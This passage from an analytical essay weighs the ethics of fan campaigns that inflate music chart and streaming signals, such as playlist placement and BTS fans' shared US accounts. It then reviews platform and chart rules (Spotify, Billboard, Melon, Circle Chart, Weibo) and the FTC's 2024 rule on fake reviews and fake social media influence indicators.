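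### Five criteria applied to two examples

Five criteria come up repeatedly in these arguments: whether the users are who they appear to be, whether they sincerely like the item, whether anyone pays, whether they disclose what they are doing, and whether their behaviour harms others. The table applies them to the playlist strategy, supposing real fans used it, and to the BTS campaign.

| Criterion | Adding a song to playlists | Streaming BTS on shared accounts |
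| --- | --- | --- |
| Real identity | Yes, if each fan uses their own playlist | Real people, but many posed as listeners in the US |
| Sincere preference | They like the song, but choose its position for effect | They like the band, but played the songs far more than they would for pleasure |
| Payment | None needed | Donations paid for accounts |
| Disclosure | Other listeners would not know | Fans recruited openly on Twitter, but chart readers would not know |
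| Harm | Small losses spread over many songs | Other albums could lose chart places, and the chart could misstate American tastes |

Sincere preference does not distinguish the two cases well, since both groups like the music and both exaggerate. Payment doesn't distinguish them much better. It matters when it buys support that would not otherwise exist, as it may have with the paid influencers in Romania, but BTS fans were spending money on a band they already loved.

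Whether users misrepresent who or where they are is a more useful test than whether their motive is strategic. A fan who adds a song to their own playlist for strategic reasons still gives the service an accurate record of what the playlist contains. But if a fan in Brazil plays the song through an American account, the service records the wrong location, and the American chart depends on accurate locations.

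Disclosure is a demanding standard for ordinary users, who cannot attach an explanation to every like. A more practical question is whether the signal should still count if everyone knew about the plan. A service might reasonably keep recommending a song that 200 fans had added to their playlists, because they do like it and other people can try it. The compiler of an American chart would have to discard plays known to come from abroad. Google could defend its test of Bing partly because it published what it had done, whereas BTS fans deleted tweets about sharing accounts after a reporter asked about them.

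By these standards, the shared accounts are unacceptable, but the playlist strategy is acceptable on a small scale. It would become unacceptable if large fan clubs adopted it and crowded out everyone else, because the harm would no longer be small.

### What platforms and charts allow

Spotify's user agreement, as BuzzFeed News quoted it in 2018, prohibited users from bypassing its territorial restrictions and from sharing passwords. Neither rule prohibited fans from adding songs to playlists, but the BTS campaign broke the terms whenever fans used someone else's login, and Spotify could have closed those accounts.

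Chart compilers mostly limit how much each person can contribute, so they don't have to judge anyone's motives. Billboard used to accept four digital copies of the same song or album in one purchase. Acosta argues in her Post45 essay that fans who bought several copies were therefore acting within the rules, although some also opened extra accounts to get round the limits of individual shops. The International Business Times reported that from 2022 Billboard counted only one digital copy per customer per week.

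South Korea's largest music service, Melon, went further and decided in May 2020 to count only one play per person per song in 24 hours, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Melon Takes Action Against 'Eumwon Sajegi', Removes Real-Time Chart*. In October 2023 it also stopped counting muted plays, according to Soompi's *Melon Announces Muted Streams Will No Longer Count Towards Its Charts*. The national Circle Chart announced a similar change but needed months to build a system that could detect muted plays, as Cho reported in *Circle Chart to stop adding muted streams to listen count*. Fans can get round the mute rule by playing songs at very low volume, so the daily limit is probably the better protection.

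Another solution is to give fans a ranking of their own. In December 2020, the Chinese social network Weibo moved entertainment to a separate trending list after fan campaigns had repeatedly crowded out public news, as Xiao and colleagues describe. Melon's Global-K Chart openly includes measures of fan activity from Korea, China and Japan (Star News Korea, May 2026). Kakao Entertainment says Melon's part of the score combines plays and downloads with signs of devotion such as likes. This largely solves the problem of disclosure, because readers know that the chart partly measures fans' effort.

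### The Federal Trade Commission's rule

In the United States, the main new law on fake engagement is the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), issued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government's consumer protection agency. Among other things, the rule prohibits fake reviews, reviews by company insiders who don't disclose the connection, and threats to suppress bad reviews. A separate section covers "fake indicators of social media influence".

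That section, which CustomsMobile's *Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence* (2024) reproduces, applies to both sellers and buyers. A buyer breaks the rule if three things are true:

- They knew, or should have known, that the indicators were fake.
- The indicators materially misrepresent the buyer's influence or importance.
- The misrepresentation is for a commercial purpose.

Sellers must also have known or had reason to know that the indicators were fake, but it is enough that a customer could use them to mislead people in this way. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators of Social Media* lists followers, views, plays, likes, saves, shares and comments as examples. A musician who buys 100,000 plays from a bot operator to impress a record company would be a clear case of such deception.

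The rule is much less likely to apply to organised fans. NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024) gives views from bots or hijacked accounts as examples of fake indicators, and a fan's own account is neither a bot nor hijacked. The shared BTS accounts are closer to what the rule bans, because fans opened them to make foreign listeners look American. But the fans were not misrepresenting their own importance, and it is unclear whether the rule would treat plays by real people as fake.

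It also leaves out much of the manipulation that search engines face. The section on fake indicators probably doesn't cover a business that pays for clicks on its Google results or for searches that change autocomplete, because the business is buying a better position rather than a number that customers can see. More general laws against deception might cover this. Political campaigns also seem to fall outside the section unless they have a commercial purpose.

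The FTC's first public enforcement of the rule was a set of warning letters, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. Companies that break the rule can face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In *Keeping it Real*, the law firm Crowell & Moring thought the letters might lead to formal cases. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026) advised marketers to check their use of reviews and influencers, and mentioned bought followers as another risk. The letters seem to have been about reviews, so it is hard to tell from them how strictly the FTC will treat fake plays and likes.
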